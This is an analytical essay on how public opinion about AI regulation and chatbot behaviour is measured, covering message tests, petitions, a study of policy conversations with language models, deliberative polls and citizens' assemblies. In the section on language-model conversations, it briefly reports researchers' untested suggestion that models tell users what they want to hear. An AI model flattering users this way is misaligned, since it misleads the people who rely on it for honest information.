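Support can also look more robust than it is if a test uses weak counterarguments. Engagious compared a pro-safety script with a "techno-optimistic" one and reported that the optimistic script contained many weak arguments, including health claims that respondents didn't believe. The pro-safety side could revise its script between rounds, and it replaced one argument with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. A fair test would let the opposing side revise its script too.

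Support in Britain also depends on whom a message opposes. *UK Compass*, a survey about Labour's political position, found that most Reform UK voters preferred a message about reining in billionaires' power over technology to a pro-business one. The message about billionaires was the only one tested that appealed to both Reform and Green voters. Some of that appeal probably comes from dislike of billionaires, so it may not extend to AI rules that affect small companies or public services.

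### From support to signatures

Battiston and colleagues also checked whether people would act on their views. They offered everyone a choice of three Change.org petitions matching the optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did so after the survey gave them a link.

Most people who said they would sign the petition didn't, even though signing takes little time. Some may have objected to giving their details to the website or just wanted to finish the survey. The study had no petition on another subject, such as health care, so it can't show whether support on AI is unusually shallow.

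The balanced petition got 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition, even though the balanced statement increased demand for intervention. Higher support for intervention in a poll therefore doesn't guarantee more political pressure.

### Ten minutes with a language model

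A conversation lets people raise their own doubts and get an answer, which a fixed list of arguments can't do. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific to talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics with the model, and a control group discussed travel. Everyone rated proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

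The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of people had discussed the same issues in groups. About half concerned American politics, such as taxes and voting. The rest concerned chatbots, for example how human-like they should be and which sources they should use. None concerned whether governments should regulate AI, so the study provides only indirect evidence on that question.

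After discussing a topic, people's answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so if one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, the average shift is 1 even though the group's overall opinion hasn't changed. Some of the movement is noise, but these discussions shifted views significantly more than the conversations about travel did, and 44% of participants said the discussion had changed their views.

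To see whether these changes resembled considered opinion, the researchers calculated the average change on each proposal, this time including its direction, and compared it with the change in the earlier deliberative poll. The changes were positively correlated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). Correlations at least this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the p-values don't measure how strong they are. The control group showed no significant correlation, so using a chatbot or answering twice doesn't by itself explain the result.

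People's answers moved closer together after group discussion in the deliberative polls, but not after the conversations with models. In the deliberative polls, the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by 0.13. After the conversations with models, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. But the rise wasn't clearly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may have had little to do with it. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and hardly changed after the conversations with models.

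Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, whereas people with opposing views are more likely to disagree. They didn't test this explanation. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some of them much more highly than others, so all six would have to share any such tendency. Researchers could instruct some models to argue against the user's starting position and see whether views then converge.

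## Deliberative polls on AI

The researchers who had people discuss policy with language models compared the results with those of earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, put questions to experts and then answer the survey again. James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, proposed the method in the late 1980s. He wanted to estimate what the whole public would think if everyone had the chance to learn about the issue and discuss it.

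### From recruitment to the second survey

In October 2023, Meta, Fishkin's lab and the consultancy Behavioral Insights Team used this method to ask people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

YouGov first surveyed 16,344 adults from its online panels and asked whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions, and about a third were. YouGov invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part. It set aside another 1,502 as a control group, which received no briefing and joined no discussions, and 1,108 of them completed both surveys. Fishkin's method calls for a random sample of the public, but people choose to join YouGov's panels. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education to make up for some of the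 differences.

Participants answered the first survey before they saw any briefing material, which presented each proposal with arguments for and against it. An advisory committee checked the material and provided many of the experts. Ideally, such a committee has members from rival sides, so that each side can insist that its best arguments be included.

The discussions took place by video in groups of about ten, moderated by software. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) explains that speakers waited in a visible queue and had up to 45 seconds each, and that the group voted on when to move to the next proposal. The software also prompted people who hadn't spoken. Near the end of each discussion, the groups wrote questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for all participants. After the last panel, participants took the survey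 again. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they didn't have to agree on anything.

### Calculating the effect

Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the participants' average scores on a proposal before and after the event, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ the control group's scores at the same times. The estimated effect of deliberation is

(*P*₂ − *P*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁).

Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of anything that would have shifted people's answers anyway, such as news about AI or having answered the same questions before. This works if participants would have changed by the same amount as the control group without deliberating.

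One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to offer the best experience, even without informing them. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), the average among American participants fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group's average fell from 5.14 to 4.77. The effect is therefore

(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59,

or about −0.6 points. Without the control group, the effect would have looked about 60% larger. Chang and colleagues report a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

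Among participants, opposition to the proposal rose from 36% to 52%, and support fell from 44% to 34%. Only 10% had answered "don't know" in the first survey, so at least some of the new opponents had changed their view rather than formed one for the first time.

The event also produces an estimate of considered opinion, here the final score of 4.15. If nobody changes their opinion of a proposal, the effect is zero, but the proposal still has a final score. Chang and colleagues stress that unchanged opinions matter too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

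### What changed in the 2023 forum

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of the four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant effect, when about seven would be expected by chance alone. Spain had 11 and the United States four, so one or two of the American effects could easily be due to chance.

The table gives the effects on several proposals, in points on the 0–10 scale. A † marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

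| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15† | −0.46 | −0.49† | −0.60† |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57† | +0.33 | +0.99† | +0.51† |
| Be as human-like as possible if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70† | −0.30 |
| Use the user's emotional cues to offer support, only if the user is informed | −0.01 | +0.62† | +0.61† | +0.15 |
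| Draw mainly on the user's national organisations for information | +0.30 | +1.01† | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Use the user's online activity to personalise conversations | −0.16 | −0.11 | +0.24 | −0.04 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | +0.24 | −0.42 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

The clearest pattern is that participants in every country became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations secretly and more willing to allow it when users know and can delete their history. In Germany, both shifts were in the same direction as elsewhere but could be due to chance. An ordinary poll that asked only whether chatbots should remember conversations would have missed this distinction.

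Other opinions hardly changed. Before the event, at least two-thirds of participants in each country thought chatbots should limit conversations to friendly companionship and avoid romance, and at least 70% thought so afterwards. Deliberation also had no clear effect in any country on opinions about whether chatbots should use people's online activity.

Participants became more positive about AI itself. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain, with smaller rises in Brazil and Germany. *Navigating the Future of AI*, from Stanford's CDDRL, which houses Fishkin's lab, reports that the shift was especially noticeable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. But Chang and colleagues don't compare participants' answers to this question with the control group's. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot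 also rose from 60% to 71%, so some people may have become more positive because they tried AI, rather than because of the discussions.

Participants learned something, but many still knew little. The share who could say what a chatbot "hallucination" is rose from 40% to 60% in Germany, from 34% to 50% in the United States and from 25% to 33% in Brazil. Yet only 24% of American participants knew what kind of data language models train on, up from 20%, and the share of Brazilian participants who could say how chatbots work fell slightly. The final scores therefore represent opinions that are better informed than those in an ordinary poll, but often not well informed. People don't need to understand training data to decide whether a chatbot should tell them that it is keeping their conversations, but they may need to understand it to answer a question about copyright.

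### AI agents

Two years later, Fishkin's lab worked with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash on a forum about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. According to *People Shaping AI*, an announcement by the centre's parent institute, Stanford FSI, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of assuming them.

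The announcement gives no percentages and mentions no control group, so it isn't evidence that discussion made people more open to risky uses. Adding a safeguard changes the proposal, and people in an ordinary poll would probably also prefer an agent that asks before it spends their money. A split-ballot experiment could measure the safeguard's effect by describing the agent with the safeguard to a random half of the sample and without it to the other half. Running the experiment before and after the discussions would show whether deliberation makes safeguards matter more to people.

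### A state law and public services

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on regulation, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The poll covered a Colorado law on AI systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. According to FPF, a privacy think tank, the law required organisations using these systems to assess their impact and manage their risks. Developers had to supply the information needed to do so, and both had to take care to prevent discrimination.

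The event had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. If people's answers varied as much as those of Americans in the 2023 forum, and the lab used the same scale, the margin of error for an effect would be about 0.5 points nationally and 0.9 in Colorado. Only three of the 144 effects in the 2023 forum were larger than 0.9. A typical shift in the Colorado group's opinion of a proposal could therefore easily fail to be statistically significant, so finding no clear change there would be weak evidence that opinion was stable.

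Colorado has since narrowed the law. Under the 2026 version, organisations no longer need a detailed risk-management policy or a lengthy impact assessment, and existing discrimination laws apply instead of a new duty, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Participants' views on the original law can't simply be applied to the new one. Someone who supported the original for its impact assessments might find the new version too weak, while someone who worried about the burden on small companies might prefer it. This is a disadvantage of asking people to study a proposal closely, since judgements that depend on its details go out of date sooner when it is amended.

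Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin, used a deliberative poll to ask about AI in three kinds of government decisions: relocating refugees, helping people on welfare into work, and granting parole. Stanford CDDRL reports that the study had a control group and that participants became more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions after learning about the specific cases.

The researchers connect the rise in support to greater knowledge, but the experiment compared people who attended the whole event with people who did not, so it can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of the discussions or the experts. If a third group received only the briefing and arguments, as in an informed survey, and its support rose as much as the participants' did, learning about the cases would be enough to explain the change.

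Their result also doesn't imply that deliberation generally makes people favour AI. In the 2023 forum, it made them less willing to let chatbots use their conversations secretly. Specific examples may reassure people who have a vague fear of "AI in government" but alarm people who have never thought about what happens to their conversations.

### Volunteers and mismatched controls

Few people are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. If YouGov had invited everyone who was interested in the 2023 forum, and the same share of invitees had attended, only about 13% of the people it first surveyed would have taken part. Chang and colleagues still describe the results as generalisable to each country's population.

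They support this by showing that participants and controls mostly gave similar answers before the event. But the controls had also said they were interested in taking part, so this compares volunteers with other volunteers. A better check would compare the volunteers with the roughly 10,900 people who were not interested, if both groups had answered the same questions. Weighting by age and education can correct for a sample with too many graduates, for example, but not if those graduates are unusually open to changing their minds.

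Suppose deliberation lowers support for a proposal by 0.6 points among the 13% who would attend, but would lower it by only 0.3 among everyone else if they came. The attendees' result would then overstate the effect on the whole public, which would be 0.13 × 0.6 + 0.87 × 0.3, or about 0.34 points. Researchers could bring in some of those who refuse, and see whether they react differently, by offering more money or letting people take part on several short evenings.

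Even among volunteers, participants and controls may differ. Goyal and colleagues explain that the organisers assign people to the two groups at random, which should make the groups similar at first. But 61% of those invited to the 2023 forum did not take part, while only 26% of the controls dropped out. Controls only had to fill in a second survey, so those who stayed may have been less interested in AI than people who spent a weekend deliberating.

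Differences between the groups before the event seem to have affected the German results. German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals beforehand, compared with one in the United States, two in Spain and three in Brazil. Chance would produce about two per country. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, was on using information from national organisations. Participants' support rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while support in the control group, which did not deliberate, fell from 6.02 to 5.49. That fall accounts for more than half of the effect. If the controls had started unusually high by chance, their score would probably have fallen anyway, making the effect look larger than it was.

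The organisers could solve the problem of uneven dropout by also giving the second survey to people who were invited but stayed away. They would then compare everyone randomly assigned to be invited with everyone randomly assigned to the control group. If the invited group's average changed by 0.24 points more than the controls' and 40% had attended, the effect on those who attended would be 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 points. This assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who don't attend, and that nearly everyone completes the second survey.

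### Sponsors and the agenda

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. The forum's main question was which principles should guide how generative AI deals with users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" among the guiding questions for the agents forum. All of these questions presuppose that companies will offer the products. None of the 36 proposals in the 2023 comparison was about government regulation or slowing development. A participant who came to think that companies should stop building human-like chatbots could oppose particular features, but no proposal expressed that view.

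Outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, helped check the briefing for the agents forum. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Collective Intelligence Project also advised the group of companies. Critics would find a reviewer with no role in planning the event more convincing, though this overlap doesn't show that the briefing was biased.

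Participants turned against companies secretly using people's conversations, even though access to them is valuable to a company like Meta, so the sponsors evidently didn't get only the answers that suited them. The wording may still have influenced how strongly participants felt. All three proposals about past conversations give the purpose as offering "the best user experience" and don't mention advertising or training new models. The wording was identical in both surveys, so it can't explain why participants changed more than the controls, but it could have raised support in both and biased the estimate of considered opinion.

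The Colorado event shows that the same lab can hold a deliberative poll on regulation. Organisers could test how much the agenda matters by letting industry critics write the briefing and proposals for a random half of the groups, then comparing both halves' final answers to a few shared questions.

### Who gets heard

In 1997 the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation favours people who are used to being listened to, and that these people are more likely to be white, male and well educated. Others may speak less, and groups may take them less seriously when they do. Sanders proposed making room for testimony, in which people tell their own stories without having to make a formal argument.

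The software's queue and 45-second limit prevent anyone from talking at length, but listeners may still give some speakers more weight than others. Many people also stay silent. Goyal and colleagues used language models to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 event on elections, climate and economic policy with 38 American colleges. On average, 28% of a group said nothing about a given proposal.

Opinion in each group tended to move toward the side that speakers had taken. On a 0–10 scale, support would typically rise about 0.8 points more in a group whose remarks averaged halfway between neutral and supportive than in one whose remarks averaged neutral. Among people who had stayed silent on the proposal, the difference was about 0.6 points. The speakers may have persuaded the silent members, or the silent members may have deferred to them. Because the event had no control group, it is also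 possible that the briefing had already convinced both the speakers and the silent members.

The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples or anecdotes, whereas bringing up new ideas made no clear difference. This pattern fits persuasion better than deference. It also somewhat eases Sanders's concern, because people without much education or practice in debate can offer anecdotes. But the coding was difficult. When four people judged which side 40 of the statements took, all four agreed on only 15.

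If men dominated the 2023 discussions, women's opinions should have moved toward men's. In Brazil, support for human-like chatbots rose from 60% to 63% among men but fell from 53% to 49% among women. In Spain, women did move toward men's position on romantic uses of chatbots, and the gap shrank from 19 points to 12. Only about 170 to 200 women took part in each country, so both changes could be due to chance. In 2022, Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn examined 21 deliberative polls and found no regular tendency for opinions to move toward those of more advantaged participants.

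### Do groups become more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that like-minded people tend to become more extreme in their views after talking to each other, because they mostly hear arguments for their own side and some want to show their loyalty to it. A group that is slightly worried about AI would therefore tend to become more worried after discussing it.

Deliberative polls try to avoid this by mixing people at random and giving them arguments from both sides. The proposal to use past conversations without telling users offers a test, because participants' average scores started on different sides of the midpoint of 5. They were slightly above it in Brazil, Spain and the United States (5.0 to 5.1) and below it in Germany (4.1). Sunstein's theory predicts that support would rise in the first three countries and fall in Germany, but it fell in all four. The most likely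 explanation is that participants everywhere found the arguments for telling users more convincing. National averages could still hide small groups that became more extreme.

Research on other subjects is divided on whether deliberation increases or reduces polarisation. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers that found about as many reporting an increase as a decrease. The results depend largely on who takes part and how researchers define polarisation. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that Democrats and Republicans moved toward agreement on several divisive proposals in an American deliberative poll on election rules and other democratic reforms.

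Goyal and colleagues measured the spread of opinion by the variance of people's scores. In the 2023 forum, the variance fell on 40 of 44 questions among participants, but it also fell on almost all of them in the control group. People's second answers tend to be less extreme even without discussion. The typical fall was 9.3% among participants and 5.8% among controls, so deliberation added only a little to the fall in variance.

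In an earlier Meta forum on bullying in virtual reality, which involved 6,342 people in 32 countries, opinions by contrast became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions among participants, but on only two among controls. A wider spread can come from people working out what they think, so it isn't necessarily a failure of the discussion. For example, someone with no strong view on monitoring private virtual spaces might, after thinking about it, come to care a great deal about either privacy or safety.

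### What an average shift hides

Suppose 20 people score a proposal at 3 and another 20 score it at 7. During the discussion, ten people from each side are persuaded by the other side and switch scores. Half of the people have changed their minds, but the average is still 5 and the spread is the same, so the usual calculation would show no effect.

Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling opinion mixing, and they measure it with a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau). To calculate it, take every possible pair of participants and check whether the person who was more supportive before the event is still the more supportive one afterwards. If *A* pairs keep their order and *B* pairs reverse it,

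τ = (*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B*).

τ is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if half of the pairs reverse. If everyone moves up by one point, τ stays at 1, because it measures only changes in order, which an average misses.

On a typical question in the 2023 forum, τ was 0.327 among participants and 0.385 among controls, who only answered the survey twice. This means that about 34% of pairs reversed their order among participants, compared with 31% among controls. The difference was small but very consistent, with τ lower among participants on 41 of the 44 questions. Most of the reshuffling happens without deliberation, presumably because people's answers vary from one survey to the next, as Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers would predict.

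Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra mixing shows people reconsidering their positions. Alternatively, deliberation may draw people's opinions closer together, which makes ordinary randomness in their answers more likely to change their order. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the forum on virtual reality, participants swapped places more often than controls on 69 of the 71 questions, even though the spread of opinion typically shrank less among participants.

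The calculation leaves out people who answered "no opinion" in either survey. In the 2023 forum, the share of such answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and stayed at about 8% among controls. Some participants therefore formed an opinion during the event, and neither τ nor the change in variance includes them.

A forum's organizers could show much of this with a table of how many people moved from support to opposition, from opposition to support, and from no opinion to either. If 20% of people switched each way on a proposal, a company or government would know that support for it was much less settled than an unchanged average suggests. The same table for the control group would show how much of the switching would have happened without the forum.

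### After the weekend

Chang and colleagues surveyed participants right after the event, so their results can't show how long the changes lasted. People may later forget the arguments they heard, or go home to friends who disagree with them. The organisers of a 2019 American deliberative poll on other issues, such as immigration and health care, surveyed people again about a year later and found that participants' voting still differed from the control group's. That suggests a lasting effect on political engagement, but people can vote differently without having kept the same opinion on each policy.

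Whether fading is a problem depends on the purpose of the poll. An estimate of what people think when they are informed doesn't become wrong because they later forget what they learned, just as a jury's verdict doesn't become wrong because the jurors forget the evidence. But a government that adopts a policy because of a deliberative poll shouldn't expect the participants, let alone everyone else, to defend it two years later.

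A deliberative poll also doesn't forecast the next ordinary poll, because almost nobody in the next sample will have deliberated. The 2023 forum had 393 American participants, out of more than 260 million American adults, so a random poll of 1,000 adults would have roughly one chance in 700 of including any of them. If news coverage persuaded a tenth of the public to think about chatbots' use of past conversations as carefully as the participants did, and their views shifted by the same 0.6 points, the national average would move by 0.06 points, too little for a normal poll to detect.

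Public debate also rarely resembles a deliberative poll. Companies and campaigners spend different amounts on advertising, people can ignore the side they dislike, and nobody makes sure that an expert answers their questions. Opinion on a proposal could therefore move in opposite directions in a deliberative poll and an election campaign.

The forum's American participants became slightly more positive about AI in 2023. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, almost two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. Labow reports that eight in ten also wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. The two results are compatible because AI had changed a great deal in three years and the questions were different. To find out whether informed Americans are now more or less worried than the public as a whole, a pollster would have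 to ask a new group of participants AP-NORC's questions before and after they deliberate, and ask a control group the same questions at the same times.

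## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

Members of a citizens' assembly have to agree on written recommendations and give reasons for them, whereas participants in a deliberative poll finish by each filling in a survey alone. Assembly members also usually study the subject for longer, often over several weekends, and may have a say in what they hear and from whom. In a Belgian panel on AI, members picked the themes, and guest speakers responded to the points they had raised (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). For an assembly in Fort Collins, Colorado, a committee of 12 residents chose the background material (Lukensmeyer, *Democracy in Practice*, 2026). A citizens' jury works in much the same way but has fewer members and usually takes less time.

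### Selection by lot

Organisers usually draw lots twice. They first invite a large random sample of the population. Few people accept, and those who do are not typical, so organisers then draw members from these volunteers, balancing the group by age, sex, education and other characteristics.

In Belgium, the organisers wrote to 16,200 people. Of these, 1,170 (7%) signed up, and 60 took part for a fee of €320 each. The organisers sent half of the letters to people in less favourable circumstances, who are less likely to accept, but 47% of the members had still been through higher education, above the target of 41%. The organisers also wanted a third of the members to be aged 16 to 25, more than their share of the population, partly because many people that age were about to vote in a European election for the first time.

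EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how volunteers differ from other people. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. 734 people completed the questionnaire, of whom 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. People with higher education made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, while people on the political right made up 11% of respondents and 7% of volunteers. Of the 40 members chosen in the second draw, 37.5% had higher education and 8% were on the political right, so the draw overcorrected for education and partly corrected for politics.

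A draw balances only the characteristics that organisers choose. The Swiss questionnaire asked for people's opinions of AI, but the organisers didn't use these to balance the assembly. For the two British juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) recruited mostly through a job website, not by lot, but tried to match the jurors' views on automated decisions to a national survey. In both groups, 64% were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions to machines. People who answer job advertisements may still be unusual in other ways.

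### Four cases

A smaller British group, the People's Panel on AI, met during the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Tennison and Davies describe in *Let's give people power over AI* how their organisation, Connected by Data, brought the panel together. Members attended events around the summit, questioned experts and tried out AI tools.

| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | UK People's Panel, 2023 | UK juries, 2019 |
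|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 | 11 | 36, in two juries of 18 |
| Selection | Two-stage lot | Two-stage lot | Random, balanced for diversity | Advertisements, then a balanced shortlist |
| Time | Six days over three weekends | Four days over two weekends | Four days | Five days each |
| Task | Set out a vision for AI in Europe | Make proposals to society and politicians | Assess the summit and make recommendations | Weigh accuracy against explanation in four cases |
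| Decision | Nine messages, almost unanimous | 20 proposals, with votes to settle choices | Seven joint recommendations | Anonymous votes on each case |
| Response | Welcome from a European Commission vice-president | Organisers offer the proposals as a basis for debate | Comments from industry and civil society | Informed official guidance |

The juries had the clearest effect on policy. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped pay for them and used their findings in guidance on explaining AI decisions. The Belgian panel first met two months after negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act, too late to shape it. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* quotes the Commission's Dubravka Šuica saying that "we should ensure we leave no one behind". The panel had asked for this in almost the same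 words, but her statement didn't commit the Commission to any particular measure.

### How much a vote reveals about the public

An assembly of 60 members would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an even split, even if everyone invited had accepted and the draw had been perfectly random, so a vote of 35 to 25 would be compatible with an evenly divided public. The margin is about 15 points for 40 members and 23 for a jury of 18.

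Those margins also assume that people answer independently, whereas assembly members spend days influencing each other. Suppose they discuss a proposal in groups of *m* people, and a share ρ of the variation in their votes comes from which group they were in. The variance of the result is then larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With six groups of ten and ρ at 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the margin for 60 people rises from 13 points to 17. The wider margin still leaves out the effect of anything that influenced the whole assembly, such as a persuasive speaker. To measure that effect, organisers would have to hold a second assembly on the same question.

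van der Veer and colleagues did so by giving the same programme to one jury in Manchester and another in Coventry. The results were similar in three of the four cases. In the fourth, on recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the same option, while Manchester's jurors split evenly between all three. If jurors had voted independently, a gap that large would turn up in at least one of four cases about 7% of the time. It could be chance, but the two discussions may also have gone in different directions.

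### Accuracy or an explanation

The juries had to choose between three AI systems. The first gave a full explanation of each decision but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as the expert and could show which factors were important, but not how it had used them. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system.

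| Case | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help explain the pattern. They thought kidney patients mainly needed to know that they had a match; one group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". They thought a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and they doubted that there was one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to spot and challenge biased decisions.

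Surveys often find strong demand for openness without asking what people would give up for it. Van der Veer and colleagues cite one in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself, but the question didn't mention accuracy. In the Swiss questionnaire, 90% agreed that AI systems should always tell users they are dealing with a machine, a much easier request to meet than one for an explanation. Hale (2026) reports in *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* that the public wants more insight into how governments use AI.

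On kidney transplants, 13 jurors said it was very or fairly important for people to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one. At least ten jurors therefore wanted an explanation but wouldn't accept more errors to get one. In criminal justice, 26 called an explanation important and 28 chose a system that offered at least a partial one. A poll finding that most people want explanations could therefore be a good guide to policy on courts but misleading on transplants.

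The choice of witnesses may have contributed to this contrast. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient and someone who supports stroke survivors. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from people the systems would judge. A rejected applicant might have made an even stronger case for explanations. The verdict also applies only where there is a real trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple, explainable model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one.

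### Conditions and new ideas

Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues that polls indicate only broadly how the public might judge different proposals for regulating AI. An assembly can also set out the conditions under which people would accept a use of AI. The Belgian panel welcomed AI that takes over paperwork in hospitals, provided that staff spend the time saved with patients instead of facing new work pressure. Someone with that view might answer either yes or no to a poll question on whether AI should do more work in hospitals.

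Members can also propose things that a pollster wouldn't have thought to ask about. Polls ask whether AI-generated content should carry a label, but the Swiss assembly wanted a label that certifies human work, backed by a digital signature. It also called for more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together, to avoid an "all-AI" world. The People's Panel suggested a flight recorder for AI models (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). It would protect companies' intellectual property in normal times, but the companies would share the record when something went wrong.

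An assembly's list of proposals isn't a ranking of public concerns. Respondents to the Swiss questionnaire could give up to two priorities for AI policy. Preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9% of the answers, and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21%. Work then became one of the assembly's five main issues, with a proposed tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Uncontrolled AI didn't become a main issue, although the members' opening statement called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. Members may have changed their priorities after learning more, or found it easier to write a proposal about retraining than one about controlling AI.

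A public vote can test whether other people accept an assembly's idea. The 20 members of the Fort Collins assembly spent 30 hours deciding what to do with the site of a demolished stadium, and proposed a mixture of uses that no interest group had suggested. The city put their plan on the ballot against a single-use plan, and Lukensmeyer reports that voters chose the assembly's. Pollsters could test support for the Swiss tax more cheaply with an informed survey that included the members' reasons for it.

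### What agreement conceals

The Belgian members approved all nine messages almost unanimously, but they were asked whether they agreed "to put this message in the report". A member could say yes to that while disagreeing with parts of the message. The organisers published the reasons members gave for abstaining or voting against. One member thought that making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage would mainly punish research. Another agreed with the message on human oversight but abstained because he had felt barely able to take part in the debate.

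A private questionnaire suggests that the agreed text gave a misleading picture of members' views on jobs. The text warned of "significant risks", including higher unemployment and a threat to many professions. Yet members' average rating of the statement that AI threatens employment, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), fell from 2.9 before the panel to 1.5 afterwards, so most members must have disagreed with it by the end. A joint text can include a concern because a few members feel strongly about it and nobody else objects, and readers can't tell such a concern from one that everyone shares.

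Belgian participants' trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on the same scale, and Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI after their assembly. Neither result has a control group like the one in Meta's 2023 forum, and the Belgian organisers say their result applies only to the people who took part.

The Swiss format also fixed the number of proposals. Members had to reduce eight groups of issues to five, then agree on two proposals for society and two for politicians in each group. An eleventh proposal for politicians, however popular, could only have been included by replacing another. Members gave the final text an average satisfaction score of 10.4 out of 11, but this score doesn't measure how close the votes between competing proposals were.

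### The organisers' influence

Petit and Oleart (2026), who watched all three weekends of the Belgian panel, make the strongest criticism of it. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that it created an appearance of public support for policies that already suited large technology companies. By their account, the organisers treated AI development as inevitable and stressed that Europe was falling behind, and most of the experts who introduced the subject were positive about it. The organisers also asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations. The organisers say this was to keep the results from going out of date, but a vision is also easier for a government to welcome without acting on it.

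The criticism of the agenda is convincing, since none of the panel's three set questions was about whether AI development should slow down or stop. The claim that the results served the industry is weaker, because members called monopolies in AI unsustainable and suggested a robot tax. According to a statement published by Press Club Brussels, EU policy didn't sufficiently address members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups. Without a second panel with a different agenda, they also can't show how much the framing changed the outcome.

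Organisers can have interests even when they try to be neutral. The Swiss assembly met at the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university, and the centre's Marcel Salathé gave the introductory lecture. The assembly proposed, among other things, lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and the earlier questionnaire had found that people trusted universities more than any other organisation to develop AI responsibly. They might therefore have made the same proposal anywhere, but a different host would have removed the doubt about whether EPFL influenced it.

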